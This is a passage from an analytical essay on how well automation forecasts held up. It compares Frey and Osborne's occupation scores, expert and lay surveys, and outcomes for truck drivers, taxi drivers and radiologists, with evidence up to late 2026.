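Coelli and Borland, economists at the University of Melbourne, argue that the labellers did not know the jobs well enough. Their main example is accountants and auditors, whom the workshop labelled automatable. O*NET's description includes interpreting records to give advice, and some of the listed tasks require interviewing staff. Coelli and Borland could not see how anyone who had read the list could call all of it automatable. They assumed that AI could not do the interpretation, but language models now routinely interpret accounts and reports. Their point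 about interviewing has held up better.

The labelling question also required labellers to assume that plenty of data was available, which left out the work of collecting it. In many professions, that work is a large part of the job. Coelli and Borland found that O*NET rates gathering information as average or above average in importance for twelve of the thirteen managerial, professional and technical occupations that the workshop labelled automatable.

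Hand-labelling only the clear cases was meant to reduce bias. *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence*, by the US think tank American Action Forum, criticises this choice. The experiments with zips and bicycles suggest that confidence is a poor guide here. The classifier also had to apply what it learned from the clear cases to hundreds of unclear ones.

Frey and Osborne treated their own labels as rough measurements that the classifier could correct, and in six of the 70 cases the final score fell on the opposite side of 0.5 from the label. Surveyors and judicial law clerks, labelled automatable, scored 0.38 and 0.41. Distribution managers, housekeeping cleaners, and hunters and trappers, all labelled safe, scored between 0.59 and 0.77. Waiters, also labelled safe, scored 0.94, presumably because the nine scales make them look much like cashiers and counter staff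 and leave out whatever else the labellers knew about the job.

Frey and Osborne wrote that robots were unlikely to match human handling of objects within a decade or two, which should have led to low risk scores for jobs that need skilled hands. But in their results, high-risk occupations require more manual dexterity on average than low-risk ones (36 against 22) and slightly more finger dexterity (40 against 36). They also require less originality (32 against 51). The estimated probability of automation was 0.90 for roofers and 0.96 for restaurant cooks.

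Moravec's paradox suggests one reason. The dexterity scale ranks skills by how demanding they are for people, so packing oranges falls in the middle, although quickly grabbing irregular objects is hard for robots. A roofer could have described the loose tiles and uneven pitches, but might not have known which of them a robot could handle. The labellers could consult the robotics literature, which Frey and Osborne cited.

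### Walsh's survey of the same 70 occupations

In early 2017 the AI researcher Toby Walsh gave Frey and Osborne's 70 occupations to much larger groups and asked which were likely to be automated within two decades. *Expert and Non-expert Opinion About Technological Unemployment* reports answers from 101 robotics experts, 200 authors from two leading AI conferences, and readers of the news site The Conversation. The readers sent 548 responses, but the results cover 473, and AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey* notes that the reason is unclear.

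On average the robotics experts marked 29.0 of the 70 occupations as at risk, the AI experts 31.1 and the lay readers 36.5. The gap between the two expert groups could easily be chance. The gap between experts and lay readers almost certainly was not, but it was modest. Within each group the standard deviation was 10 or 11 occupations, so the counts of two experts picked at random would often differ by more than the expert and lay averages did. The lay median was 37, the same as the number the Oxford workshop had labelled automatable. That may be partly because the readers came to the survey from an article that discussed Frey and Osborne's study.

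The widest gaps were these:

| Occupation | Experts who expected automation | Lay readers who expected it | Oxford label | Oxford score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist | 12% | 39% | Not automatable | 0.43 |
| Electrical engineer | 6% | 33% | Not automatable | 0.10 |
| Civil engineer | 6% | 30% | Not automatable | 0.019 |
| Technical writer | 31% | 54% | Automatable | 0.89 |

Walsh's design varies knowledge of AI but keeps knowledge of the job almost constant. Every respondent got a link to a description of each occupation, and the survey did not ask accountants about accounting. In the equation for the ideal test, it therefore compares forecasters' general error and measures little of the own-job advantage, *d*. The closest to an Insider group are the robotics experts judging electrical engineers, because some of them were Fellows of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers.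 Only 6 per cent of the combined experts expected machines to take over electrical engineering, the same share as for civil engineering, so closeness to the job seems to have made no difference there.

Beliefs about AI explain the gap better. Walsh also asked when there would be an even chance of computers matching an ordinary worker in most occupations. The median answer was 2061 among the AI experts, 2065 among the robotics experts and 2039 among the lay readers. Across the groups, people who gave later dates marked fewer occupations as at risk. Walsh took the experts' caution as a reason to dampen public expectations, but it could also mean that they underestimated how fast their own field was about to move.

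### Tasks instead of whole jobs

The most influential criticism came in 2016 from the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, who argued that machines usually take over tasks rather than whole occupations. Two people with the same job title can do very different tasks. According to Epoch AI, the economists combined a survey in which workers reported their own tasks with Frey and Osborne's scores, estimated how each task related to the scores, and used the result to rate individual jobs. The share of jobs rated high-risk fell to 9 per cent across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

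The drop from 47 to 9 per cent probably overstates the effect of domain blindness, even though the study used the same judgements about AI and better information about the work. Coelli and Borland show that Frey and Osborne's scores bunch near 0 and 1, whereas an estimate built from many small task differences tends to move workers' scores towards the middle. Fewer workers then cross the 0.7 line, even if the average risk hardly changes. The two figures also cover different countries. Later work still points the same way as the study. In 2019 Duckworth and colleagues asked 156 experts in machine learning and robotics to rate tasks instead of jobs and, according to Epoch AI, also found few occupations that machines could take over entirely.

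Frey and Osborne anticipated some of this, writing in 2013 that their probabilities described full automation and left out cases in which machines free workers for other tasks. When a journal published the study in 2017, they kept the 47 per cent figure and repeated that they were not estimating how many jobs machines would take. Osborne also helped re-rate job prospects for *The Future of Skills* (2017), which put about 20 per cent of workers in the vulnerable category. The lower figure isn't a straightforward correction, because that study was about employment in 2030, which depends on more than what machines could do.

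### Employment since the forecast

Many readers took the 47 per cent as a forecast of displacement. *Oops the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022), from the US think tank ITIF, describes it as an estimate that technology would probably eliminate 47 per cent of US jobs within 20 years. Frey and Osborne had explicitly disclaimed that reading, as they were estimating technical feasibility over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". But they also wrote that computers were likely to replace workers in high-probability occupations "relatively soon", and they suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, so they were partly responsible for the misreading. Employment figures can show whether the popular version of the forecast was right and whether the ranking of occupations was useful.

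Michael Handel made the most detailed comparison in a 2022 review for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Handel also read the 47 per cent as a fall in employment. The review covers 27 occupations that well-known writers on automation had used as examples, a different list from Frey and Osborne's. Employment in the 27 grew by 7.5 per cent between 2008 and 2018, against 6.6 per cent for all occupations. The table compares some of these changes with the Oxford scores, but this is only a rough check because about half of the decade came before the forecast.

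| Occupation | Oxford label | Oxford score | Change in jobs, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | None | 0.99 | −50.9% |
| Loan officers | Automatable | 0.98 | −3.5% |
| Cashiers | Automatable | 0.97 | +2.8% |
| Paralegals | Automatable | 0.94 | +13.7% |
| Forklift and similar drivers | Automatable | 0.93 | +0.8% |
| Retail salespersons | None | 0.92 | +0.5% |
| Housekeeping cleaners | Not automatable | 0.69 | −0.3% |
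| Computer programmers | None | 0.48 | −41.3% |
| Interpreters and translators | None | 0.38 | +49.4% |
| Reporters | None | 0.11 | −28.3% |
| Lawyers | Not automatable | 0.035 | +8.5% |

Telemarketers had the highest score of all 702 occupations, and their numbers halved. According to the Bureau's research, the main causes were "do not call" registers and caller ID. Programmers lost jobs mostly to offshoring, and reporters to the internet's effect on readership and advertising. As with bank tellers and the smartphone, neither a telemarketer nor an AI researcher would have been looking for these causes.

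The Bureau's economists research individual occupations, including the technology that workers use, but their own ten-year projections were still badly wrong for some of these jobs. They expected programmer jobs to fall by 3 per cent and translator jobs to grow by 22 per cent, but programmer jobs fell by 41 per cent and translator jobs grew by 49 per cent. Their projection of 7.8 per cent growth for the 27 occupations together was almost exactly right, because the errors cancelled out.

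Coelli and Borland tested whether the Oxford scores helped to explain which occupations gained or lost jobs between 2013 and 2018. The scores, which relied on machine-learning researchers' judgement, added nothing once Coelli and Borland had accounted for how routine and how manual each job was, a cruder classification that labour economists already used. Five years is a short time over which to test a forecast about new technology.

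Later studies give the ranking somewhat more support. *Assessing the employment impact of technological change and automation*, a paper from Cedefop, the European Union's agency for vocational training, followed occupations that earlier research had called fully automatable. Five years later, they were more likely than others to have grown slowly or shrunk, but the average decline was only about 2 per cent. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, used US data for 2019 to 2024 and found weaker employment in Frey and Osborne's high-risk and medium-risk occupations than in the low-risk ones. Wages rose in all three groups. Those years include the pandemic, which hit cooks, waiters and shop staff hard. Many of their occupations had high scores, so automation may not explain the employment gap.

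### Writing and economics since 2022

Frey and Osborne scored creative work as safe because they thought computers were unlikely to master it within a few decades. Language models have since made much of that assumption wrong. Broady and colleagues review the three bottlenecks and conclude that recent systems have narrowed or removed many of the old limits. In one experiment they cite, people rated jokes by ChatGPT as at least as funny as jokes by humans. Writing, editing and programming rank high on a later exposure index that draws on how people use Microsoft's Copilot assistant. In 2013, editors scored 0.055, application software developers 0.042, and mathematicians, whose open problems AI has since begun to settle, 0.047.

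These occupations are close to the labellers' own. Machine-learning researchers write programs and papers and use mathematics every day, so if not understanding an occupation were the main source of error, their assumptions should have been most accurate here. The scores now look too low, and the researchers misjudged AI, the subject they knew most about. In their defence, they were asking about the complete automation of a job, and machines have not completely replaced editors or mathematicians.

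Technical writers fit the pattern less well. The workshop labelled them automatable almost a decade before any machine could draft a usable manual. In 2017 more than two-thirds of Walsh's experts disagreed with that label. Walsh sided with the experts and concluded that technical writers had little to fear, because programs could write short news reports but were a long way from writing long, detailed documents. Language models now draft long documentation in minutes, so on technical feasibility the lay readers and the Oxford workshop have been more accurate so far. Neither group necessarily understood the job better. The lay readers had just been reading about a poker program that beat leading players, and may have been more impressed by AI. A technical writer would probably point out that much of the work is finding out from engineers how a product actually behaves, which neither the experts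 nor the lay readers had much reason to think about.

Walsh also doubted that economists had much to worry about, even if machines took over parts of their work. Language models now do some of that work, such as writing statistical code and summarising research, so the 39 per cent of lay readers who expected automation look less naive than they did in 2017. That does not yet make them right about jobs, because Broady and colleagues found that occupations with high scores on the Copilot index gained both jobs and pay between 2019 and 2024.

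Neither forecast period has ended, since Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" lasts until about 2033 and Walsh's two decades until 2037. Walsh's experts could still prove right about technical writers if employers keep the writers to check what the models write. Frey and Osborne's high scores for roofers and restaurant cooks, and their 0.79 for drivers of heavy trucks, could also prove right by 2033.

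## Truck and taxi drivers: dates missed and duties overlooked

*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) listed truck driving, along with cleaning, among the manual work that computers could not do because nobody could write down its rules. This argument was an early version of what Autor later called Polanyi's paradox. In 2013, Frey and Osborne gave heavy-truck driving a 0.79 probability of computerisation.

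### The left turn

The best-known illustration of the argument is the left turn in Levy and Murnane's *The New Division of Labor* (2004). A driver turning left across oncoming traffic on an American road has to judge the speed of several vehicles at once, watch the lights, notice a pedestrian about to step off the kerb, and guess what everyone else intends. Levy and Murnane found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules that would let a computer do the same. They gave no date, but their book was about which work computers would leave to people, so readers could fairly take this judgement as a forecast.

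The evidence at the time supported Levy and Murnane. In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered a million dollars to the team whose driverless vehicle could finish a course of about 140 miles through the Mojave desert. The best entry got a little over seven miles. But five vehicles finished a similar course the following year, and in October 2010 Google revealed that its cars had covered 140,000 miles on public roads with a person ready to take over. Engineers had used laser scanners, detailed maps and software that learned from examples to recognise what was on the road, without finding the rules Levy and Murnane had in mind.

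Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT emphasized the contrast in their 2011 book *Race Against the Machine*, and Frey and Osborne repeated it in 2013. Driving soon became the usual example of a job about to be automated.

Levy and Murnane were wrong about the technology, but their forecast stayed accurate longer than its reputation suggests. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, first opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in October 2020, in the suburbs of Phoenix. Someone who became a taxi driver at 21 because of what the book said would have been 37 by then. The left turn was also a good example. In 2018 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Waymo's test cars near Phoenix still had trouble turning left across fast traffic.

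### The promised dates

In September 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said ordinary people would experience self-driving cars within five years. Carlos Ghosn, the head of Nissan, promised in 2013 to have several commercially viable self-driving models ready by 2020. Chris Urmson, who led Google's project, told a TED audience in 2015 that his elder son would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was determined he would not need one. Ford said in 2016 that it would have taxis without steering wheels in service in 2021. In April 2019 Elon Musk expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road within about a year.

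All these dates were missed. When Urmson's four and a half years ended in late 2019, Waymo was carrying a limited group of customers around Phoenix, mostly with an employee at the wheel. Ford shut down Argo AI, the company developing its system, in 2022.

The engineers' unfamiliarity with these occupations does not explain their errors very well. They were outsiders to taxi driving and trucking, but the task they misjudged was driving a vehicle through traffic, which most adults can do and the engineers did themselves. Their own skill may even have misled them. As Moravec's paradox would suggest, driving feels easy to people who have done it for years, and a car that can handle an ordinary commute looks nearly finished.

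The remaining part is hard because it consists of rare events. About 1.1 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year for sixty years covers less than a million miles, so it would take more than a hundred such lifetimes to reach the average distance between deaths. Suppose a company wants to show that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers. If the cars kill people at a rate of *p* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is about

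*e*^(−*pn*)

For a car as dangerous as a human driver, this chance drops below 5 per cent when *pn* reaches about 3, at roughly 275 million miles. Researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, published this calculation in 2016. Google's 140,000 miles in 2010 were about one two-thousandth of that distance. Companies can shorten the test by counting minor crashes as well as deaths, and by running simulations, but the calculation shows that an impressive demonstration was little help in predicting the date.

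The calculation did not require experience as a taxi driver. The people announcing the dates also needed to attract investors and customers, like the transplant entrepreneurs Brown and Michael studied, so some may have privately expected a longer wait.

### Four million jobs, or 294,000

Other forecasters largely accepted the dates and estimated the effect on drivers. In March 2017 researchers at Global Policy Solutions, a think tank, wrote that a rapid transition to autonomous vehicles would probably eliminate more than four million jobs, including those of delivery, truck, bus and taxi drivers. 24/7 Wall St.'s *How Self-Driving Truck Will Take Over Truck Driving Jobs* (2018) cited that figure alongside a contrasting forecast of a growing driver shortage. The American Trucking Associations, which represents employers, estimated that the industry was 48,000 drivers short and would be 175,000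 short by 2025.

The stakes were high for workers without degrees. In a ranking cited by the Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, heavy-truck driving came fifth by number of jobs among occupations that paid at least the national median wage and did not require a bachelor's degree.

Gittleman and Monaco (2020), who both worked at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, concluded in *Truck-Driving Jobs* that predictions of millions of lost jobs were overstated. Their first objection was that people who quoted a figure for truck drivers often misunderstood the government's classification of occupations. The broadest category combines truckers with delivery drivers and people who sell goods from their vehicles, which is partly why a 2015 map by the broadcaster NPR showed truck driver as the most common job in much of the country.

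Their next objection was that truckers do more than drive. The duties include:

- coupling the tractor, which has the engine and cab, to the trailer
- inspecting the vehicle and the load, and securing the load
- refuelling and making small repairs
- loading and unloading
- paperwork, and dealing with customers at both ends

Most of these duties were easy to look up. Brookings' *Automated trucking's rapid rise overlooks the need for skilled labor* made the same point using O*NET, the database that Frey and Osborne used, so a forecaster could have learned it there. Some duties are less obvious. When a truck breaks down on an American highway, federal rules require the driver to set out warning triangles or flares behind it. Waymo and Aurora, a driverless-truck developer, asked to use flashing lights on the cab instead. The regulator refused in December 2024 and granted a temporary waiver only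 in October 2025.

Gittleman and Monaco's last objection was that some kinds of trucking would be much easier to automate than others. They thought long-haul highway driving would be the easiest, but most truckers make shorter trips on local roads. Boing Boing's *Vast majority of truck-driving jobs are not under threat from automation* (2019) quotes their conclusion that level 4 automation would "not come close to eliminating the need for all drivers". (A level 4 vehicle needs nobody on board as long as it stays within set conditions, such as particular roads or weather.) They also noted that cheaper trucking might take freight from the railways, which would raise demand for the remaining drivers.

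The most detailed estimate came from *Driverless?* (Viscelli 2018). Steve Viscelli, a sociologist at the University of Pennsylvania, counts as an Insider because he had trained as a trucker and driven long-haul for several months to research an earlier book. For the forecast he also interviewed engineers, investors, trucking companies, drivers and unions. He compared six ways companies might use self-driving trucks, including convoys led by a human driver and trucks that drive themselves while the driver sleeps in the back. He thought the most likely was a relay, in which a local driver would take the trailer to a depot beside the highway, a driverless tractor would haul it to another depot near its destination, and a second local driver would deliver it.

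On that scenario the jobs at risk were those of long-distance drivers who do few specialised tasks. The figures below are his.

| Type of driving | Drivers | Average yearly pay | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long distance, full trailer for one customer | 211,000 | $46,641–$53,690 | Significant job loss |
| Long distance, combined freight | 51,000 | $69,208 | Significant job loss |
| Long distance, parcels | 32,000 | $59,660 | Significant job loss |
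| Ports | 75,000 | $28,783–$35,000 | Uncertain |
| Local pickup and delivery | 877,670 | $35,610 | Strong job growth |

The three long-distance groups total 294,000, or 14 per cent of the roughly 2.1 million heavy-truck drivers whom earlier forecasts had classed as at risk. Viscelli expected the relay depots to create more than 100,000 jobs, and thought that cheaper freight and online shopping might eventually create more driving jobs than automation destroyed. But he expected the new jobs to pay much less unless new labour protections were introduced.

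His figures also complicate the argument about overlooked duties. Those duties protect local drivers, who do many of them, but the long-distance drivers in the table do little besides drive. The popular picture of a trucker alone on the interstate for days was accurate for them. Outsiders went wrong by applying it to everyone whose job title is "truck driver".

A forecaster who in 2017 expected all 2.1 million heavy-truck jobs to disappear by 2026 would have been wrong by nearly 2.1 million, since almost none have. A forecaster who knew the job as well as Viscelli did but believed the engineers' dates would have predicted a loss of 294,000, an error 86 per cent smaller. Someone who knew nothing about trucking but doubted the dates would have avoided nearly all of the error. So the forecasts do not show that ignorance of the job caused more error than misplaced faith in the technology. There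 will be no clear test of whether knowing the job improves forecasts until driverless trucks are common.

### What AI experts and the public expect

In April 2025 Pew Research Center published *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, which compares the answers of AI experts and US adults to the same questions. Sixty-two per cent of the experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers over the next twenty years, compared with 33 per cent of the public. Another 21 per cent of the public were unsure.

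The two groups often gave similar answers about other jobs. Losses were expected for cashiers by 73 per cent of each group, and for journalists by 60 per cent of experts and 59 per cent of the public. The public was more likely than the experts to expect losses among teachers (43 per cent against 31) and in jobs overall (64 per cent against 39), but the experts were nearly twice as likely to expect them in trucking. One expert told Pew that truckers would "be gone in 10, 20 years probably". Jeff Gottfried, a Pew researcher, told NBC Miami that the experts based their view on improvements in driverless vehicles.

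The experts' answers to Pew are not clear evidence of domain blindness. AI researchers would know about the vehicles and might not know about the coupling and the paperwork, but Pew asked only whether there would be fewer jobs. An expert who knew a great deal about trucking could still say yes, and Viscelli also expected fewer long-distance jobs. The public's answers are no easier to interpret. Some people may have been thinking of a relative's work, while others may never have seen a driverless vehicle, though many had already used a chatbot. Pew did not report truckers' answers separately, and the twenty years it asked about run until about 2045.

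### Driverless taxis and trucks in late 2026

Robotaxis are now an ordinary service in parts of the United States. Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025 and was operating in 15 US cities by the end of October 2026, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). FutureSearch, a forecasting company, reports that Waymo's paid rides rose from 250,000 a week in April 2025 to 500,000 in March 2026, and that Waymo still described the weekly total as "over half a million" in November. If a taxi driver gives two rides an hour for forty hours a week, half a million weekly rides are the work of about 6,000 full-time drivers.

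Waymo's service is still some way from replacing everything a driver does. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, uses state data to show that Waymo's staff helped its cars remotely 161,824 times in California between July and September, about four times per hundred rides. The cars drove 47.9 per cent of their miles without a passenger. But their collisions fell from 291 in the previous quarter to 201, even though they drove 18 per cent more miles.

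In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars had entered construction zones, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". In response, Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). It had also suspended them for more than two months earlier in the year.

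These pauses count against an assumption that Viscelli took from the developers he interviewed, many of whom expected self-driving trucks to manage highways soon and local streets perhaps decades later. Waymo's cars carried paying passengers through city traffic for five years before the company offered the public freeway rides in late 2025. Trucks have not kept strictly to the expected order either. In 2021 Gatik, a California company, took the driver from behind the wheel of delivery trucks on a seven-mile route for Walmart in Arkansas, about four years before Aurora launched driverless trucks on the highway between Dallas and Houston. A highway has fewer surprises than a street, but a loaded truck at full speed needs more than 500 feet to stop, so its computer has to detect hazards much earlier. Even an Insider's forecast relied on engineers for this part, and they seem to have been too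 confident.

Driverless trucking is still small. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that Aurora's autonomous vehicles had driven 440,000 miles by June, about what four or five long-haul drivers cover in a year. Aurora's chief executive is Chris Urmson, who had hoped his son would not need to take a driving test. The company has introduced a second generation of trucks and has a preliminary agreement to supply 500 to the carrier Hirschbach in 2027 and 2028. According to *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), from the Chinese finance site CFi.CN, Aurora plans to have 200 driverless trucks working by the end of 2026 and lost $270 million in the second quarter on revenue of $2 million. Federal rules limit a human trucker to 11 hours of driving a day, so a driverless truck might do the work of two people or slightly more. Even then, 200 trucks would replace fewer than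 500 of Viscelli's 294,000 drivers.

Aurora's rivals are close behind. In September Kodiak said that its safety case, the documented argument that its trucks are safe enough, was 93 per cent complete for long-haul work and that it planned to start by the end of the year, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). Its first driverless trucks had carried sand to oilfields in West Texas, mostly off public highways, a kind of specialised haulage that Viscelli had expected to be safe from automation for longer. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reports that Volvo and its partners have also launched a service in Texas.

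Employment figures do not yet show any displacement of truckers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.7 million heavy-truck jobs in 2012 and about 2.2 million in 2024. Taxi employment is harder to measure because most ride-hailing drivers are self-employed, and the Bureau's survey of employers leaves them out.

The main forecasts compare with events as follows.

| Forecast | Forecaster | State of things in late 2026 |
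|---|---|---|
| Nobody will find the rules for driving in traffic (2004) | Levy and Murnane | Right about the rules, wrong that machines needed them |
| Ordinary people will ride in self-driving cars within five years (2012) | Sergey Brin | Three years early for Phoenix, much more for most places |
| More than a million robotaxis in about a year (2019) | Elon Musk | Far too early |
| Over four million jobs lost in a rapid transition (2017) | Global Policy Solutions | No rapid transition so far |
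| A shortage of 175,000 truckers by 2025 (2017) | American Trucking Associations | Probably far too high: its estimate for 2021, a record at the time, was about 80,000 |
| Up to 294,000 long-distance jobs at risk, with no firm date (2018) | Viscelli | Too early to judge |

The median forecast of AI researchers surveyed in 2016 was that machines would drive trucks better than human truckers by 2027. That may prove roughly right for some Texas highways but too early for the rest of the country.

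### What the drivers expected

There is less evidence about drivers' own forecasts, and most of it is anecdotal. A columnist for Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade magazine, recalled how truckers reacted when Mercedes-Benz showed a truck that could partly drive itself. It was a level 3 vehicle, so a person had to stay ready to take over, but reporters called it driverless and truckers cried, "There goes our livelihood." The columnist told them that no such change would come soon, and has been right so far.

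If the columnist remembers accurately, these Insiders made the same mistake as the Outsiders, although professional pride would have pushed them toward the opposite one. They knew all about the coupling and the paperwork, but this did not reassure them, perhaps because they too were relying on headlines about the technology.

People close to the industry also made errors. A columnist for FleetOwner, another trade magazine, expected level 3 trucks to reach the market within about ten years, with fully trained drivers paying attention behind the wheel. That was a sensible guess given how fleets adopt equipment, but developers such as Aurora pursued trucks with no driver because the savings come mainly from not needing one.

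Taxi drivers left a better record of what they expected, because many of them invested in their trade. In New York a taxi needs a medallion, a permit that owners can sell, and its price reflects what buyers think the right to run a cab will earn over many years. In 2014 medallions sold for more than $1 million, and many of the buyers were drivers. By 2018 the price had dropped below $200,000. Reckless lending had inflated the earlier price, so it was not purely a forecast, but buyers who expected their trade to collapse would not have borrowed so much. Uber and Lyft caused most of the decline, using human drivers and a phone app. Like bank tellers, the taxi drivers did not foresee this despite their experience of the work.

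Truckers' organisations have lately been fighting driverless trucks more than forecasting them. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that the Teamsters union sued to have California's new rules on autonomous trucks repealed, and that days later the state gave Aurora and Kodiak its first permits to test them. The lawsuit shows that the union takes the trucks seriously, but the union would have reason to sue whether it expected to lose ten thousand jobs or a million.

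## Radiologists: Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast

In autumn 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten. According to the podcast Data Skeptic, he compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has already run over the edge of the cliff. The ten-year deadline passed in autumn 2026.

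The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, recalls that two other leading AI researchers were on stage and neither objected. Gans himself found the argument compelling. Others made similar forecasts that year. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher at Stanford, told The Economist that a radiologist might be in more danger from machines than the radiologist's own executive assistant. Langlotz (2019) recounts in *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?* that Ziad Obermeyer and Ezekiel Emanuel, both doctors but not radiologists, expected machine learning to displace much of radiologists' work.

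Hinton knew as much about image recognition as anyone. In 2012 he and two of his students had built the neural network that set off the sudden improvement in computer vision. He knew radiology mainly from the patient's side. His first wife had died of ovarian cancer, and his second wife also had cancer. He had noticed that doctors measured her tumour crudely, giving its width in centimetres although it was shaped like an octopus.

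In a June 2026 interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, Hinton admitted that he had not known enough about what radiologists do. His "model for radiologist" was a former student with a medical degree who "didn't particularly like people" and so took a job just interpreting scans. Forecasters seldom admit so plainly that they did not understand an occupation, but this explanation came after the fact, and Hinton gave it second. His first reason was that he had not expected cheaper scan reading to lead to so many more scans.

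Hinton had given other accounts of the forecast before that. In late 2024, in Valence's *AI Unpacked with Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton*, he said he had been talking about scans and had been off by a factor of two or possibly three. He was confident that in about ten years an AI would read almost all scans and a doctor would still check them. That would be about 18 years after the original forecast, or 3.6 times the original five, which is later than his own correction factor suggests. In 2025 he emailed the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and was wrong on timing but not direction, as quoted on the blog New Savanna (2025).

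### What the job consists of

Radiologists check other doctors' requests for scans, choose how to carry out the scans, oversee the examination, interpret the images, write a report and discuss it with the requesting doctor. Some also teach, talk to patients or perform procedures guided by live images. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* cites a study that Hinton could have consulted. It followed staff radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 and found that they spent 36 per cent of their time interpreting images.

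One of Mousa's readers objected that many radiologists now work remotely and rarely deal with patients or other doctors. Jeff Chang, who used to read 150 to 200 studies in a night shift, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, that replacing the profession had never made much sense. But his old night shifts sound close to the job Hinton had in mind. As with the long-haul trucker, Hinton's picture fitted some radiologists and he applied it to all of them.

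Interpreting images is also more than one task. Langlotz, a radiologist, pointed to a catalogue with nearly 20,000 terms for disorders and things seen on images. The AI tools cover a small part of it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had approved 46 radiology AI products by 2020 and more than 700 by 2025. But most of them "look for one thing", the radiologist Charles Kahn says in The New York Times' *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (2025). About 60 per cent of the models deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of the scans American hospitals do.

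Within those limits, the tools flag suspected clots and bleeds, move urgent scans up the queue, measure organs and draft parts of the report. One tool at the Mayo Clinic saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* reports that roughly half of American radiologists now use AI in some way.

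### How well the tools work in hospitals

The five-year forecast was not far off for standard tests. In 2017 a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Such tools had more trouble in hospitals. Mousa reports that a tool's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital it was not trained on, and that of the 2024 models whose makers gave the number of test sites, 38 per cent had been tried at only one. One radiologist told her about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

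Before Hinton's forecast, radiologists had already used an earlier generation of software to read mammograms, the X-rays used to look for breast cancer. The FDA approved it in 1998. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, paid $7 extra for each mammogram read with it, and by 2010 doctors were using it on about 74 per cent of mammograms. A study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that doctors at the seven clinics with the software did 20 per cent more biopsies without finding more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

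Newer software has done much better. In Sweden two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to that arrangement or to one in which an AI first scored each mammogram for risk. Two radiologists then read the highest-risk images and one read the rest, with the AI's marks to help. The AI group needed 44 per cent fewer readings, and doctors found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in that group, compared with 5.0 in the other. Final results in 2026 showed that the AI group had no more cancers diagnosed between screenings than the other group. This is the best evidence that AI can take over a large share of reading work. But a radiologist still looked at every image, and American clinics would save less work because they usually have only one radiologist read each mammogram.

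Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how radiologists use an AI's predictions. They recruited 227 radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely, and used the records of 324 patients. Each radiologist estimated the probability that a chest X-ray showed certain abnormalities. Sometimes they also saw the patient's clinical history, the AI's probabilities, or both. The researchers scored the answers against the pooled judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

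The AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Giving them the clinical history, which the AI did not have, cut their average error by 4 per cent. The AI's predictions improved the radiologists' accuracy when they showed with high confidence that an abnormality was absent, and reduced it when they were uncertain.

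Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people combine evidence. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't, and the model uses their logarithms:

log odds after seeing the AI = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log odds from the radiologist's own reading)

An ideal reasoner has *b* = *d* = 1. The radiologists had a *d* of about 1 and a smaller *b*, so they gave the AI too little weight. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's prediction should multiply those odds by four. The right answer is then 50 per cent. With a *b* of 0.5, the odds only double, and the radiologist reaches 33 per cent.

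If radiologists had only underweighted the AI's predictions, they would still have done better with the AI than without it. But they also treated its predictions as independent of their own readings, although both came partly from the same X-ray, so they in effect counted some of the evidence twice. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals would do best to give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. Their AI model dates from 2019 and used only the X-ray, so a newer system with access to the patient's records might justify giving more cases to the AI.

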